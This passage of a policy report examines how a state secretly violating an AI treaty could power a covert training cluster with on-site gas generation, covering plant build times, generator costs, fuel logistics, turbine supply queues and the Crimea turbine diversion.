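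The largest private plants are still unfinished. Chevron has a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW from an off-grid gas plant in Reeves County, Texas, starting in 2028. SpaceX wants to build 35 turbines with a total capacity of 748 MW at Starbase, its launch site in Texas (TechRadar, *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center*, 2026).

| Site | On-site generation | Status in late 2026 |
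|---|---|---|
| Southaven, temporary turbines | 1,775 MW at its peak in July | Running, with removal under way |
| Abilene | 360 MW | Running |
| Vantage VA2, Virginia | 132 MW | Running |
| Southaven, permanent plant | 1,200 MW | Permitted, replacing the temporary turbines |
| Starbase | 748 MW | Proposed |
| Reeves County | 2,670 MW | Due in 2028 |

At these sites, the plants that have run total about 2.3 GW, nearly four-fifths of which was xAI's trailers, and the plants still to come total 4.6 GW. The table leaves out many projects, but planned capacity probably exceeds the capacity that has run across those too, because announcing a plant costs far less than building one. Similarly, large customers have asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, and the chairman of the state's utility commission has said that much of it may never materialize.

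Politics has also slowed construction. Texas effectively stopped connecting new data centers to its grid in August 2026 and halted emissions permits for them in September, though the state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews on November 16. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to block approvals until the state passes a law on data centers. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans $24 billion gas power plant, data center project in Texas*. RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence firm cited by TechRadar, counted at least 47 major projects that faced permitting delays or organized opposition in 2026.

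A government building a covert cluster would not have to hold a hearing or win a ballot. The time companies spend on physical construction is therefore a much better guide to how long a cheating state would take than the time they lose to permits.

### How fast a plant can go up

xAI installed hundreds of megawatts in months, twice. In Southaven it had at least 495 MW on the site five months after it bought the land. Between mid-March and the end of July 2026 it added roughly another 1,280 MW.

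From August 1 to December 18, 2025, xAI installed about 3.6 MW a day. In the spring and summer of 2026 it installed about 9.5 MW a day, helped by larger machines that averaged about 30 MW each. A 150 MW plant for the reference cluster would take about six weeks to install at the slower rate and a little over two weeks at the faster one.

A state might not match this. xAI started on the site of an old power station, and it could get trailer-mounted turbines even though buyers of some large turbines wait more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report that The Vanguard USA cites. Trailer-mounted turbines also still need construction work. At Southaven, xAI laid concrete pads, ran gas, water and power lines, and installed at least ten transformers and two buildings that probably hold switching equipment.

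A cheating country that did not care about air pollution could save time by not fitting the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust. On January 8, 2026, xAI had still not finished fitting this equipment to turbines that were due on site three weeks earlier. Trinity had told the state that those turbines would not run until the controls were in place.

Small turbines on trailers are the fastest to install. Permanent plants take longer, and Chevron's plant for Microsoft will not deliver power until 2028. A covert cluster that started with trailer-mounted turbines could be training within months, but it might have to keep using these less efficient machines for years.

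Fines did not slow xAI much because they are small compared with the revenue a data center can earn. The maximum penalty in the NAACP's case is $124,426 per day of violation. By Cleanview's revenue estimate, a data center using 495 MW would bring in $14 million to $16 million a day, more than 100 times as much.

### Why these plants are poor evidence about hiding one

xAI did not hide its data centers. The chamber of commerce announced the first one at a press conference, and in satellite images the word "MACROHARD" is legible on the roof of Colossus 2. The company was slow to tell the public how many turbines it had, which is a much smaller thing to conceal than a power plant.

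xAI also built near many potential witnesses. Nine schools and at least ten congregations are within three miles of the Southaven turbines, and the neighbors had lawyers and reporters to call. A state could choose a remote site, forbid anyone nearby to talk about it, and close the airspace to private planes. It would never release the emails. Foreign inspectors could then use only one method in the table, photography from above, and at Southaven people took the photographs after they already knew where to look.

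The courts also made a difference. The lawsuit over the turbines continued even though the Justice Department wanted them to keep running and told the judge that national security depended on them. In a covert project, the government would own the plant, and nobody could bring such a suit.

Some evidence suggests that a private power plant would be hard to hide. xAI spent $20 million on reducing noise, and people still heard the turbines a mile away. The plant also needed a consultant, a landowner, a gas supplier and a regulator, all of whom kept records. A secret plant would need most of the same people, and some of them might reveal it.

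Companies sometimes try to hide what they are building, with mixed results. SpaceX applied to build a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, under the name Tombstone Resources LLC. A representative later told residents that SpaceX's name "draws attention", according to Teslarati's *SpaceX hid behind another name in the Arizona desert*. The company's involvement became public on November 4, 2026, when its staff appeared at a town hall. The alias concealed the owner, but the application still described a 747-acre site with up to nine buildings.

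## What would gas power cost, and how would the fuel arrive?

xAI, Crusoe, Vantage and Chevron all chose natural gas for their private plants. A covert cluster that copied them would buy its generators once, but it would need gas every day for as long as the chips ran. In late 2026, gas costs about eight times as much in Europe and East Asia as in the United States, so the price of power depends heavily on where the cluster is.

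### How gas generators work

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rings of blades, which turn a shaft that drives both the compressor and a generator. A simple-cycle turbine works alone, while a combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. Combined-cycle plants are 50% to 80% more efficient than simple-cycle ones, according to Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. They work for SemiAnalysis, as do Holbrook and colleagues. The firm sells data on the on-site power market and expects that market to grow quickly.

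The most efficient combined-cycle plants use gas turbines of more than 250 MW each. The turbine cores weigh 300 to 500 tons and need special barges, rail cars or trailers. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that building and testing such a plant takes 24 to 30 months, and that planning can stretch the total to four to six years. One of these turbines would be far too big for a 100 MW site, but manufacturers also pair one or two smaller gas turbines with a steam turbine.

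An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine with a longer shaft and a generator on the end. It can go from cold to full output in 5 to 10 minutes. Industrial turbines are similar in size but built for use on the ground. They run cooler and cost less to service, but burn more fuel. xAI rented its first turbines in Memphis, which were 16 MW industrial machines.

Gas engines work like car engines. The smaller ones run at about 1,500 revolutions a minute and fit in a shipping container. The larger ones run at about half that speed, can be 45 feet long and take up to ten months to install. Engines tolerate dust, heat and impure fuel better than turbines do, and they waste less fuel at partial load, but they need frequent service. Pandey and colleagues suggest a minor service every 2,000 hours, so a site running 24 engines around the clock would need about two services a week.

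Fuel cells are the current alternative to burning gas. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, which produces electricity. Bloom Energy gets nearly all orders. Data center developers like fuel cells because they emit little air pollution and so get permits more easily, an advantage that would matter less to a cheating state. The stacks that make up a fuel cell wear out after five or six years. An off-grid site also needs supercapacitors, which release stored electricity quickly, to handle sudden jumps in load. Holbrook and colleagues put the usual ratio at about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells.

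| Generator | One unit | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Price per kW | Installation after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 9,450 | $1,700–2,275 | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | about 10,500 | $1,500–1,800 | Weeks |
| Large combined-cycle plant | 627 MW | 6,230–6,550 | $1,090–2,600 | 24–30 months |
| High-speed gas engine | 3–5 MW | about 8,600 | $1,700–2,000 | Weeks |
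| Medium-speed gas engine | 7–20 MW | about 8,600 | $1,700–2,000 | Up to 10 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 6,000–7,000 | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks |

Most of these figures come from Pandey and colleagues. The aeroderivative heat rate and the size of the combined-cycle plant come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). The engine heat rate comes from a gas contract for a planned Texas campus, where Holbrook and colleagues report that 150 million cubic feet a day would run about 750 MW of engines, or roughly 8,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The industrial turbine figure is an assumption based on the investment bank Lazard's range of 10,275 to 11,175 Btu per kilowatt-hour for simple-cycle plants.

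EIA's price for fuel cells is $8,287 per kilowatt, more than twice what Pandey and colleagues report. EIA assumes a 10 MW plant, and a large order should cost less per kilowatt, but that may not explain the whole difference.

### Cost per megawatt-hour

The earlier cost example came to $61 per MWh. It assumed that generators cost $1,000 per kilowatt, which in 2026 is too low for any generator small enough for a 100 MW site.

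A realistic price also depends on how many spare machines the site needs. Suppose again that each machine works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others, and that the operator buys the smallest fleet that will fall short of 100 MW for less than a day a year. With 4.25 MW engines, the site needs 24 running and must install 30, or 127.5 MW in all. With 34 MW aeroderivative turbines, it needs three running and must install five, or 170 MW.

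For the engines, the calculation runs as follows:

- **Capital:** 127,500 kW × $1,850 is $236 million. At 8% over 20 years, that costs $24 million a year, or $27.40 per MWh.
- **Staff and maintenance:** about $8 per MWh, which is close to what EIA's figures imply for plants like these.
- **Fuel:** 8.6 million Btu per MWh × $3.50 is $30.10 per MWh.

The total is about $66 per MWh. The fuel price is close to the US benchmark, Henry Hub, which traded at $3.40 per million Btu on November 30, 2026. EIA expects it to average $2.88 in 2027, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026). The benchmark excludes the cost of moving gas to the site.

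The table repeats the calculation for the other generators and for two higher gas prices. The combined-cycle case assumes a cost of $2,500 per kilowatt and two 100 MW plants, so that one can run alone. Small combined-cycle plants are less efficient than the best large ones, so the case uses a heat rate of 7,500, which is typical of older plants.

| Fleet for a 100 MW load | Price per kW | Capital per MWh | Total, gas at $3.50 | Total, gas at $16.60 | Total, gas at $27 |
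|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 gas engines, 127.5 MW | $1,850 | $27 | $66 | $178 | $268 |
| 11 industrial turbines, 137.5 MW | $1,650 | $26 | $71 | $209 | $318 |
| 340 fuel cells, 110 MW | $3,500 | $45 | $76 | $161 | $228 |
| 5 aeroderivatives, 170 MW | $2,275 | $45 | $86 | $210 | $308 |
| 2 small combined-cycle plants, 200 MW | $2,500 | $58 | $92 | $191 | $269 |

With cheap gas, the two combined-cycle plants cost more than the engines, although they are the most efficient plants in the table. They save only about $4 per MWh in fuel, while their extra capital costs $31 per MWh.

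These totals probably understate what a company would pay. Holbrook and colleagues say that a power plant for an off-grid data center typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. A 100 MW site in a hot climate might hold 70 MW of computing equipment, so its power plant would cost about $350 million, compared with $236 million for the engines. The difference would raise the engine total from $66 to $79 per MWh. Batteries account for some of that difference. At Lazard's prices, two-hour batteries with half the capacity of the engines would cost $34 million to $74 million and add $4 to $9 per MWh.

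### Comparison with published estimates

Published estimates cover an enormous range, mostly because they assume very different running hours.

| Source | Plant | Cost per MWh | Running hours assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazard | Simple-cycle | $144–276 | 10–15% of the year |
| EIA | Simple-cycle | $173 | Mainly at peak demand |
| Lazard | Combined-cycle | $51–129 | 90% down to 30% |
| EIA | Combined-cycle | $77 | At most 40%, because of an emissions rule |
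| EIA | Combined-cycle | $56 | No limit |
| BloombergNEF | Combined-cycle, global benchmark | $102 | Not stated |

The figures come from Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) and *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026), a press release from the energy research firm BloombergNEF.

Lazard's simple-cycle figure is consistent with the $71 for industrial turbines because the two assume different running hours. Utilities run simple-cycle plants only when demand peaks, so a year's capital charge is spread over a few hundred or a thousand hours of output. A training cluster would run the same machines all year. At the 73% capacity factor of the eleven-turbine fleet, Lazard's other assumptions give $61 to $76 per MWh.

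The estimates for combined-cycle plants also differ because sources disagree about what the plants cost to build. EIA uses $1,086 per kilowatt, which includes an increase of about 20% to reflect shortages of turbines and labor. Lazard uses $1,450 to $2,100 and reports recent quotes of $2,400 to $2,600. The consultancy E3 (2026) expects a median of about $2,500 for plants that open in 2030. BloombergNEF says the capital cost of US turbines doubled in two years. EIA's $56 is therefore best read as a minimum.

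Even at $2,500 per kilowatt, though, a large combined-cycle plant running 90% of the time on $3.50 gas would produce power for about $61 per MWh. Such a plant would suit a 500 MW site better than a 100 MW one, if the operator could wait for construction and had backup power. Cleanview reports that off-grid developers have mostly turned to mobile units, aeroderivatives and engines instead, because large turbines are hard to get.

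### Pipeline gas and imported gas

On November 30, 2026, the benchmark gas price was $27.06 per million Btu in Europe and $27.17 in Japan and South Korea, according to Boursorama's *Les contrats à terme sur le gaz naturel américain reculent*. Both averaged about $12 in 2025. Most of the increase comes from the war in the Middle East, which damaged liquefied natural gas (LNG) export plants and cut shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* reports that traffic had begun to recover after an interim peace agreement in June but was still well below its earlier level.

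American gas stays cheap because exporters cannot ship much more of it. Chilling gas to about −162°C turns it into a liquid that takes up one six-hundredth of the space, and the US plants that do this were running near full capacity in November, according to Energy News Beat's *Two Gas Markets This Winter*. High prices abroad can't increase US exports much until companies build more plants.

Each extra dollar in the price of gas per million Btu adds $8.60 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from gas engines. The 100 MW site would spend about $26 million a year on gas at $3.50 and about $203 million at $27. An importing state might pay less than the spot price. Japan's average import price in October was $16.59, because most of its gas comes under long-term contracts that follow the price of oil. The engines would produce power for about $178 per MWh at that price and about $139 at 2025 prices.

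Expensive gas also changes which machine is cheapest. If fuel cells cost $3,500 per kilowatt, they become cheaper than engines once gas passes about $8 per million Btu, but if EIA's higher fuel-cell price is right, gas would have to pass about $37.

A state that burns its own gas gives up the export price if it could have sold the gas abroad, whatever the gas cost to extract. If its export terminals and pipelines are already full, it loses little export revenue.

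### Twenty-two million cubic feet a day

At a heat rate of 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site uses:

*100,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,500 Btu = 22,800 million Btu a day*

A cubic foot of pipeline gas holds about 1,037 Btu, so the site burns about 22 million cubic feet a day. It would burn about 24 million with industrial turbines, 20 million with engines and 15 million with fuel cells. Total demand for US gas, including exports, was about 124 billion cubic feet a day at the end of November, more than 5,000 times the site's use. A large producer would have no trouble finding this much gas, but would have to get it to the site.

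One pipeline about 8 inches in diameter would be enough. In Louisiana, a company is building 13.2 miles of 36-inch pipe to carry a billion cubic feet of gas a day. If length and pressures stay the same, a pipe's capacity rises roughly with its diameter to the power of 2.5, so an 8-inch pipe could carry about 22 million cubic feet a day. As a check, the same rule gives about 130 million for the 16-inch line that Crusoe planned for Abilene, which is more than the 80 million or so that a 360 MW plant there would need.

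One Texas developer budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile pipeline extension, or about $3.9 million a mile. At that price, every ten miles of pipe would add about $4.50 per MWh for the 100 MW site, though the small pipe it needs should cost less than one for a giant campus.

A pipeline near the site does not guarantee a supply of gas. Holbrook and colleagues note that a customer needs a firm contract for a daily quantity, and often for a minimum pressure, because a pipeline operator can cut off customers without one when the line is full. Turbines may need their own compressors if the pressure is too low. To keep running through a one-day break in the line, the 100 MW site would need about 280,000 gallons of LNG in storage.

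### Bringing gas by truck

A road tanker carries about 10,000 gallons of LNG, which turns back into roughly 800,000 cubic feet of gas. The 100 MW site would need about 28 tankers a day, or one every 51 minutes. If each round trip took 12 hours, including loading and unloading, the site would need 14 tankers in constant use. It would also need storage tanks and equipment to warm the liquid back into gas.

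Trucks can also carry compressed natural gas (CNG), which needs no chilling but takes up more room than liquefied gas. Large modern trailers hold roughly 350,000 to 500,000 cubic feet, so the site would need 44 to 63 deliveries a day. Older steel trailers hold about 150,000 cubic feet, so the site would need closer to 150.

| Site load | Gas per day | LNG tankers per day | CNG trailers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
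| 10 MW | 2.2 million cubic feet | 3 | 4–6 |
| 100 MW | 22 million cubic feet | 28 | 44–63 |
| 500 MW | 110 million cubic feet | 138 | 220–314 |

Trucks could easily supply one 10 MW part of a divided cluster. They could also supply a 100 MW cluster, but a snowstorm or a strike would stop it within days unless the site had large tanks. A 500 MW cluster would need a tanker about every ten minutes, so a pipeline is the only sensible choice.

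A standard LNG carrier holds about 3.6 billion cubic feet of gas, enough to run the 100 MW site for more than five months. But a ship can unload only at a terminal with large insulated tanks, and most terminals feed the national pipeline network. An importing state would probably send the gas through that network and use trucks only for the last stretch to the site, if at all.

### Trucks as a bridge, and a pipeline that came late

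Commercial sites use trucked gas mainly as a temporary supply. Holbrook and colleagues describe suppliers such as VoltaGrid, which lease generators and bring compressed natural gas by road, as a "virtual pipeline", until the permanent plant and pipeline are ready. A state that needed power quickly could do the same.

Project Jupiter, the campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in New Mexico, is too big to supply by road. Once complete, its 2.45 GW of fuel cells would burn about 370 million cubic feet of gas a day at full output, which would take about 460 LNG tankers a day to deliver. The campus needs a new pipeline, called Green Chile, and the contract required the builder, Transwestern, to have it in service by August 15, 2026. Federal regulators had not approved a route by then, and on August 14 Transwestern filed a new in-service date of February 1, 2027. To meet it, the company would need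 approval faster than any comparable project on record. Holbrook and colleagues instead expected the first gas in April or May 2027.

Jupiter had problems besides the pipeline. The developer had already dropped its original turbines for fuel cells after a fight over air pollution, and in August the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings.

Approvals take up much of the time needed to build a pipeline. The 13.2-mile line in Louisiana needs 19 months from its federal filing to its first gas. In Texas, developers can build private lines within the state with far less federal involvement, but they have no power to take land for them, so one landowner who refuses access can force a new route. A government could take the land, but it would still have to make or buy the pipe, dig the trench, and weld and test the line.

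### Building next to the gas

A site beside a gas field or a trunk pipeline needs only a short connection. It needs no fuel trucks, the gas price includes little for transport, and the operator can add generators later without rebuilding the supply line. This is much of why developers favor West Texas, where oil wells produce gas as a by-product and producers need somewhere to send it.

Gas straight from a well may contain liquids or other impurities, and Holbrook and colleagues note that changes in gas quality can force operators to adjust a generator or reduce its output. Wells also decline quickly. A very good new shale well may start at 20 million cubic feet a day, about what the 100 MW site needs, but its production usually falls by more than half in the first year. The site would therefore need several wells or a connection to a larger field. A trunk pipeline avoids both problems because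 it carries treated gas from many wells.

This option is open mostly to states with large gas industries. The United States, Russia, Canada, Qatar, Turkmenistan and Algeria all produce more gas than they use. China produces more than half of its own gas and imports more by pipeline from Central Asia, Russia and Myanmar, so it also has many possible sites, although part of its supply is expensive LNG. European countries mostly have dense pipeline networks but import much of their gas, so a site there could get fuel easily but at a high price. Japan and South Korea import almost all of their gas by ship and would have the fewest choices.

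Even in a gas-producing country, the choice of sites is limited. The site needs 22 million cubic feet a day of spare pipeline capacity, which older or smaller lines may lack, as well as roads, data links and staff. Pipelines, gas fields and LNG terminals are also large and fixed in place, and foreign governments have already mapped most of them.

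## Could a cheating state get the turbines?

The gas costs above assume that a state can buy generators at the going price. In late 2026 it would also have to wait for them. The three companies that build most of the world's gas turbines are booked up for years, and a new customer would probably not get a large turbine before 2029 or 2030. But many more companies make smaller generators, and a 100 MW cluster could run on 30 gas engines, 11 industrial turbines or five aeroderivatives.

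### Why few companies make large turbines

BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 26 turbine makers with 44 assembly plants. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan hold about 66% of manufacturing capacity.

The hardest part of a turbine to make is the hot section, the rows of blades just after the combustion chamber. In the most advanced turbines, the gas reaches 1,400 to 1,600°C, above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloys. The blades survive because air flows through channels inside them, a ceramic layer covers them, and in the best designs each blade is a single crystal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and hot metal under stress tends to crack along the boundaries between them. To cast a single crystal, a foundry pours the alloy into a ceramic mold and slowly lowers the mold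 out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A spiral passage near the bottom lets only one crystal through, which grows to fill the mold.

Few foundries can do this reliably, and they also sell to jet engine makers. In Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out*, a sales director at Siemens Energy calls large castings and forgings, including blades and rotors, the tightest bottleneck. A turbine maker has a reason to blame its suppliers, but independent engineers agree. In POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, two experts from EPRI, a utility-funded research institute, say manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted those parts on site later. They add that qualifying a new supplier is slow, and that the few companies that can forge large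 rotors mostly work for several turbine makers already.

### The queue in late 2026

BloombergNEF expects turbine factories worldwide to add 35 GW of annual capacity and reach 102 GW by 2030, which implies about 67 GW today. Demand is much higher. The head of Mitsubishi's US business expects it to pass 100 GW in 2026 for the second year running, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*, a Chinese report of an interview in Nikkei.

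| Maker | Turbines on order | Delivery for a new customer | Factory plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | At least 130 GW expected by the end of 2026, including reservations | 2030 to 2032 | 30 GW a year by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders in June 2026, and 90–100 GW expected by September with reservations | About 2029 | Expanding; shipped 6 GW from April to June 2026 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines in August 2026 | 2029 to 2030, with few slots left | Double its 2024 capacity by 2030 |

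The GE Vernova figures come from dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* and MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The Siemens Energy figures come from S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) and Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). Mitsubishi's backlog figure comes from Penrod's *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026).

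The three have about 260 GW of orders between them. BloombergNEF estimates that they can build about 44 GW a year now and will be able to build 72 GW a year by 2030, so the existing orders would keep them busy until about the end of 2030. Siemens Energy's own figures imply a similar wait. At 6 GW a quarter, it would need almost three years to ship 69 GW, and its executives quote lead times of three years or more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the usual wait before the boom was about 18 months.

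Many of these orders are reservations. A customer pays a fee to hold a place on the production line and signs a firm order later, within six to 12 months on average at Siemens Energy. Siemens Energy's *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025* attributes a sharp rise in cash flow to customer advances, including reservation fees. GE Vernova has collected more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for one SoftBank site in Ohio, although shipments will not pick up until 2028. GE Vernova had 62 GW of turbines on order or reserved in September 2025 and 83 GW three months later. It expects to have 130 GW at the end of 2026, more than double the September 2025 figure.

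Prices have risen as well. GE Vernova charges 10% to 20% more for comparable contracts than it did at the end of 2025, and Mitsubishi's prices are up about 20% in a year.

Turbine factories are expanding slowly. Mitsubishi will spend $490 million to double the output of its plant near Savannah, Georgia, according to *Mitsubishi to double power turbine factory capacity at Georgia plant* (Van Brimmer, 2026). GE Vernova expects to have about 80% of its new factory equipment in place by the end of 2027, and each new machine then takes another six to 12 months to reach planned output. BloombergNEF thinks a glut could follow the current wait for turbines, as it has after earlier booms, if AI needs less power than expected, construction projects slip or customers switch to cheaper batteries. A treaty limiting AI training could also cause a glut, because it would cancel many of the data centers that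 now compete for turbines.

### How buyers got around the queue

AI companies ordered substitutes instead of waiting for large turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that getting around the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens was "far easier than many had feared". Their firm sells data on the substitutes, but the orders support their conclusion. By September, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers. The reference cluster's plant would be about 0.2% of that capacity.

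Some buyers went to smaller makers. Ansaldo Energia of Italy is selling eight turbines of about 80 MW each to a data center project in Texas, with the first due in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary that makes industrial turbines, is expanding by nearly 80%, and Doosan Enerbility of South Korea is more than doubling its capacity.

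Smaller turbines have queues too. The EPRI experts say that data centers compete directly with utilities for machines of 30 to 100 MW, and that orders for turbines under 20 MW hit a record in 2025. Kawasaki, which makes small and medium turbines in Japan, has about five years of orders ahead. Aeroderivative turbines share parts and factories with jet engines, so their makers compete with airlines for both.

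Companies have responded by converting existing jet engines. FTAI Power turns the CFM56, the engine on older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s, into a generator of about 25 MW, and ProEnergy does the same with engines from wide-body aircraft. Airlines have retired many of these engines, which already have finished hot sections. The conversion still needs a new combustor to burn gas, an extra turbine stage to drive the generator, and new controls. Few companies can design these.

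A cheating state could also use rented or trailer-mounted turbines, as xAI did in Memphis and Southaven. Dynamis, which builds mobile power plants, has ordered 119 turbine cores from Siemens Energy, totaling more than 1.7 GW, according to *Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* (2026). At about 14 MW each, eleven of them would more than cover the reference cluster, so this order could equip ten such sites.

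A resale market has also appeared, because some developers bought turbines for projects that failed and others ordered them without having a site. In the clearest public case, Holbrook and colleagues report, a buyer took over someone else's delivery slot for 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above once all costs were included. Resale buyers get a turbine within a couple of years, while a factory order takes about five. If a state paid 46% extra for the whole five-turbine aeroderivative plant in the gas estimates, the plant's capital cost would rise from $45 to about $66 per MWh. A government that wanted the cluster badly enough could probably accept that increase.

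The supply of used turbines should grow, because many off-grid plants are temporary and their owners will have machines to move or sell once they connect to the grid. Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, expects the cost of off-grid power to push data centers back to utilities (Penrod 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). He has reason to prefer that outcome, since utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's turbine orders in 2024 and 2025. If he is right, thousands of megawatts of nearly new equipment would come up for sale.

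Piston engines have grown fastest. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts or more, up from 12 a year earlier, and engine makers account for most of the growth. Utilities buy few engines, so data centers face less competition for them. Engines also avoid the blade problem because their parts don't need single-crystal metal. The gas in a cylinder is at its hottest for only a moment in each cycle, and water cools the walls. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to almost three times the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines at the Shackelford County campus, plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Its 2025 output alone would be more than 800 engines at 4.25 MW each.

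A plant also needs switchgear and transformers, which are in short supply too. POWER Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports waits of several years for large power transformers and high-voltage switchgear. An off-grid site can avoid some of these waits, because the largest transformers raise a plant's voltage for long-distance transmission, and a data center next to its generators can take their power at medium voltage. It still needs medium-voltage equipment, which other data centers are also trying to buy.

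### Which states could supply themselves

A state with its own turbine industry would not have to buy abroad and could have its order filled first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before commercial ones. China and Russia own many of their turbine makers outright. But this would delay other customers, and some of them would ask why.

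The table lists machines made in the states with the most reason to avoid foreign suppliers. The last column uses the same reliability rule as the gas estimates.

| Country | Machine | Size | Units for a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | CGT25, from the state shipbuilder CSSC | 25–30 MW | 6 |
| China | G50, from Dongfang Electric | 50 MW | 4 |
| Russia | GTU-25P, from UEC in Perm | 25 MW | 6 |
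| Russia | GTD-110M, from UEC-Saturn | 110 MW | 2 |
| Iran | MGT-30, from MAPNA | 25 MW | 6 |
| Iran | MGT-70, from MAPNA | 160–185 MW | 2 |

**China** has the strongest position of the three. From the early 2000s, GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi let Chinese partners assemble their large turbines but withheld the hot-section design, and Chinese plants depended on them for blades and major repairs. China has since developed its own machines. Dongfang's G50 started commercial operation in 2023, and a separate state program first fired a 300 MW turbine in October 2024. Both have short track records, and the G50 is less efficient than the latest foreign machines. The CGT25 is the more proven choice for a small plant. It derives from a Ukrainian naval turbine that China licensed in the 1990s, and Chinese warships and pipeline stations use it. Chinese companies such as Weichai, Yuchai and Jichai also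 build gas engines in quantity.

S&P Global expects China's gas-fired fleet to grow from about 164 GW in 2025 to 270 GW in 2035, or about 10.6 GW a year. A 150 MW plant is 1.4% of one year's growth. Nearly all the new plants will be very large combined-cycle plants, so the equipment for a covert cluster would more likely come from shipbuilding, the oil industry or engine factories.

**Russia** has had more trouble. The first version of the GTD-110 broke down often, and Reuters reported in 2018 that the redesigned version had been seriously damaged during testing the previous December. The redesigned version has entered service only recently. Power Machines, the other big Russian maker, builds a turbine of about 170 MW based on a Siemens design it once made under license. Together the two companies aim to build roughly ten large turbines a year, but they had delivered only a handful by 2025.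 Russia's smaller turbines are more dependable. The Perm factory adapts them from an airliner engine, and Gazprom has used hundreds of them to pump gas through its pipelines. Six 25 MW units would be a small order for an industry of that size.

**Iran** built its turbine industry under license. In the early 2000s MAPNA began building the V94.2, a Siemens design from the 1980s, under an agreement with Ansaldo. It has since made well over 100, an average of at least five a year, and also makes blades. In 2016 Siemens agreed to license a more modern turbine to MAPNA, but the deal lapsed after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. In October 2022 an Iranian official announced that Iran would sell Russia 40 turbines, but it is unclear how many Russia received. MAPNA's main machine is old and less efficient than current models, and Iran needs all the turbines it can build, since it was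 more than 10 GW short of electricity in recent summers. These figures predate the 2026 war, which may have reduced MAPNA's output.

States without a turbine industry must import turbines, but some already have many. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates run large fleets of gas turbines, and either government could move a few from an existing power station without buying anything. Saudi Arabia also hosts assembly and repair workshops for foreign makers. A poorer state with few turbines would have to buy openly, and a 150 MW purchase would be noticeable in a country whose whole grid has only a few thousand megawatts.

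Some importing countries have foreign-owned factories. For example, Siemens Energy builds the turbine cores for Dynamis's order at a factory in Lincoln, England. A government could force such a factory to supply it, but the parent company would find out.

### The turbines that went to Crimea

The best-documented case of a state diverting turbines happened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The peninsula depended on Ukraine for most of its electricity, so Russia planned two gas plants there totaling 940 MW. Russia had no reliable large turbine of its own, and the European Union had banned the sale of energy equipment to Crimea.

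In 2015 a Russian state-owned company, Technopromexport, bought four SGT5-2000E turbines (formerly called the V94.2) through Siemens' joint venture in St. Petersburg. The buyer said they were for a new power plant at Taman, on the Russian side of the Kerch Strait. Siemens has said that the contract barred their use in Crimea and that the buyer repeatedly confirmed this in writing.

Reuters reported in mid-2015 that the turbines were likely to end up in Crimea, and in July 2017 that they had arrived. Its journalists photographed large objects under tarpaulins at the port of Feodosia. Siemens first said it had no evidence of this. Within days it acknowledged that at least two of the four had gone to Crimea against its will, and later that month it said all four had. Technopromexport claimed to have bought the turbines on the secondary market and had them modernized in Russia.

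The consequences for Russia were mild. Siemens sued in Moscow to get the turbines back and lost. It stopped delivering power equipment to state-controlled customers in Russia and sold its share in a Russian company that made control systems. The EU imposed sanctions on three companies and three people, including a deputy energy minister. Russian engineers installed the turbines without Siemens, and both plants reached full power in March 2019, about a year late.

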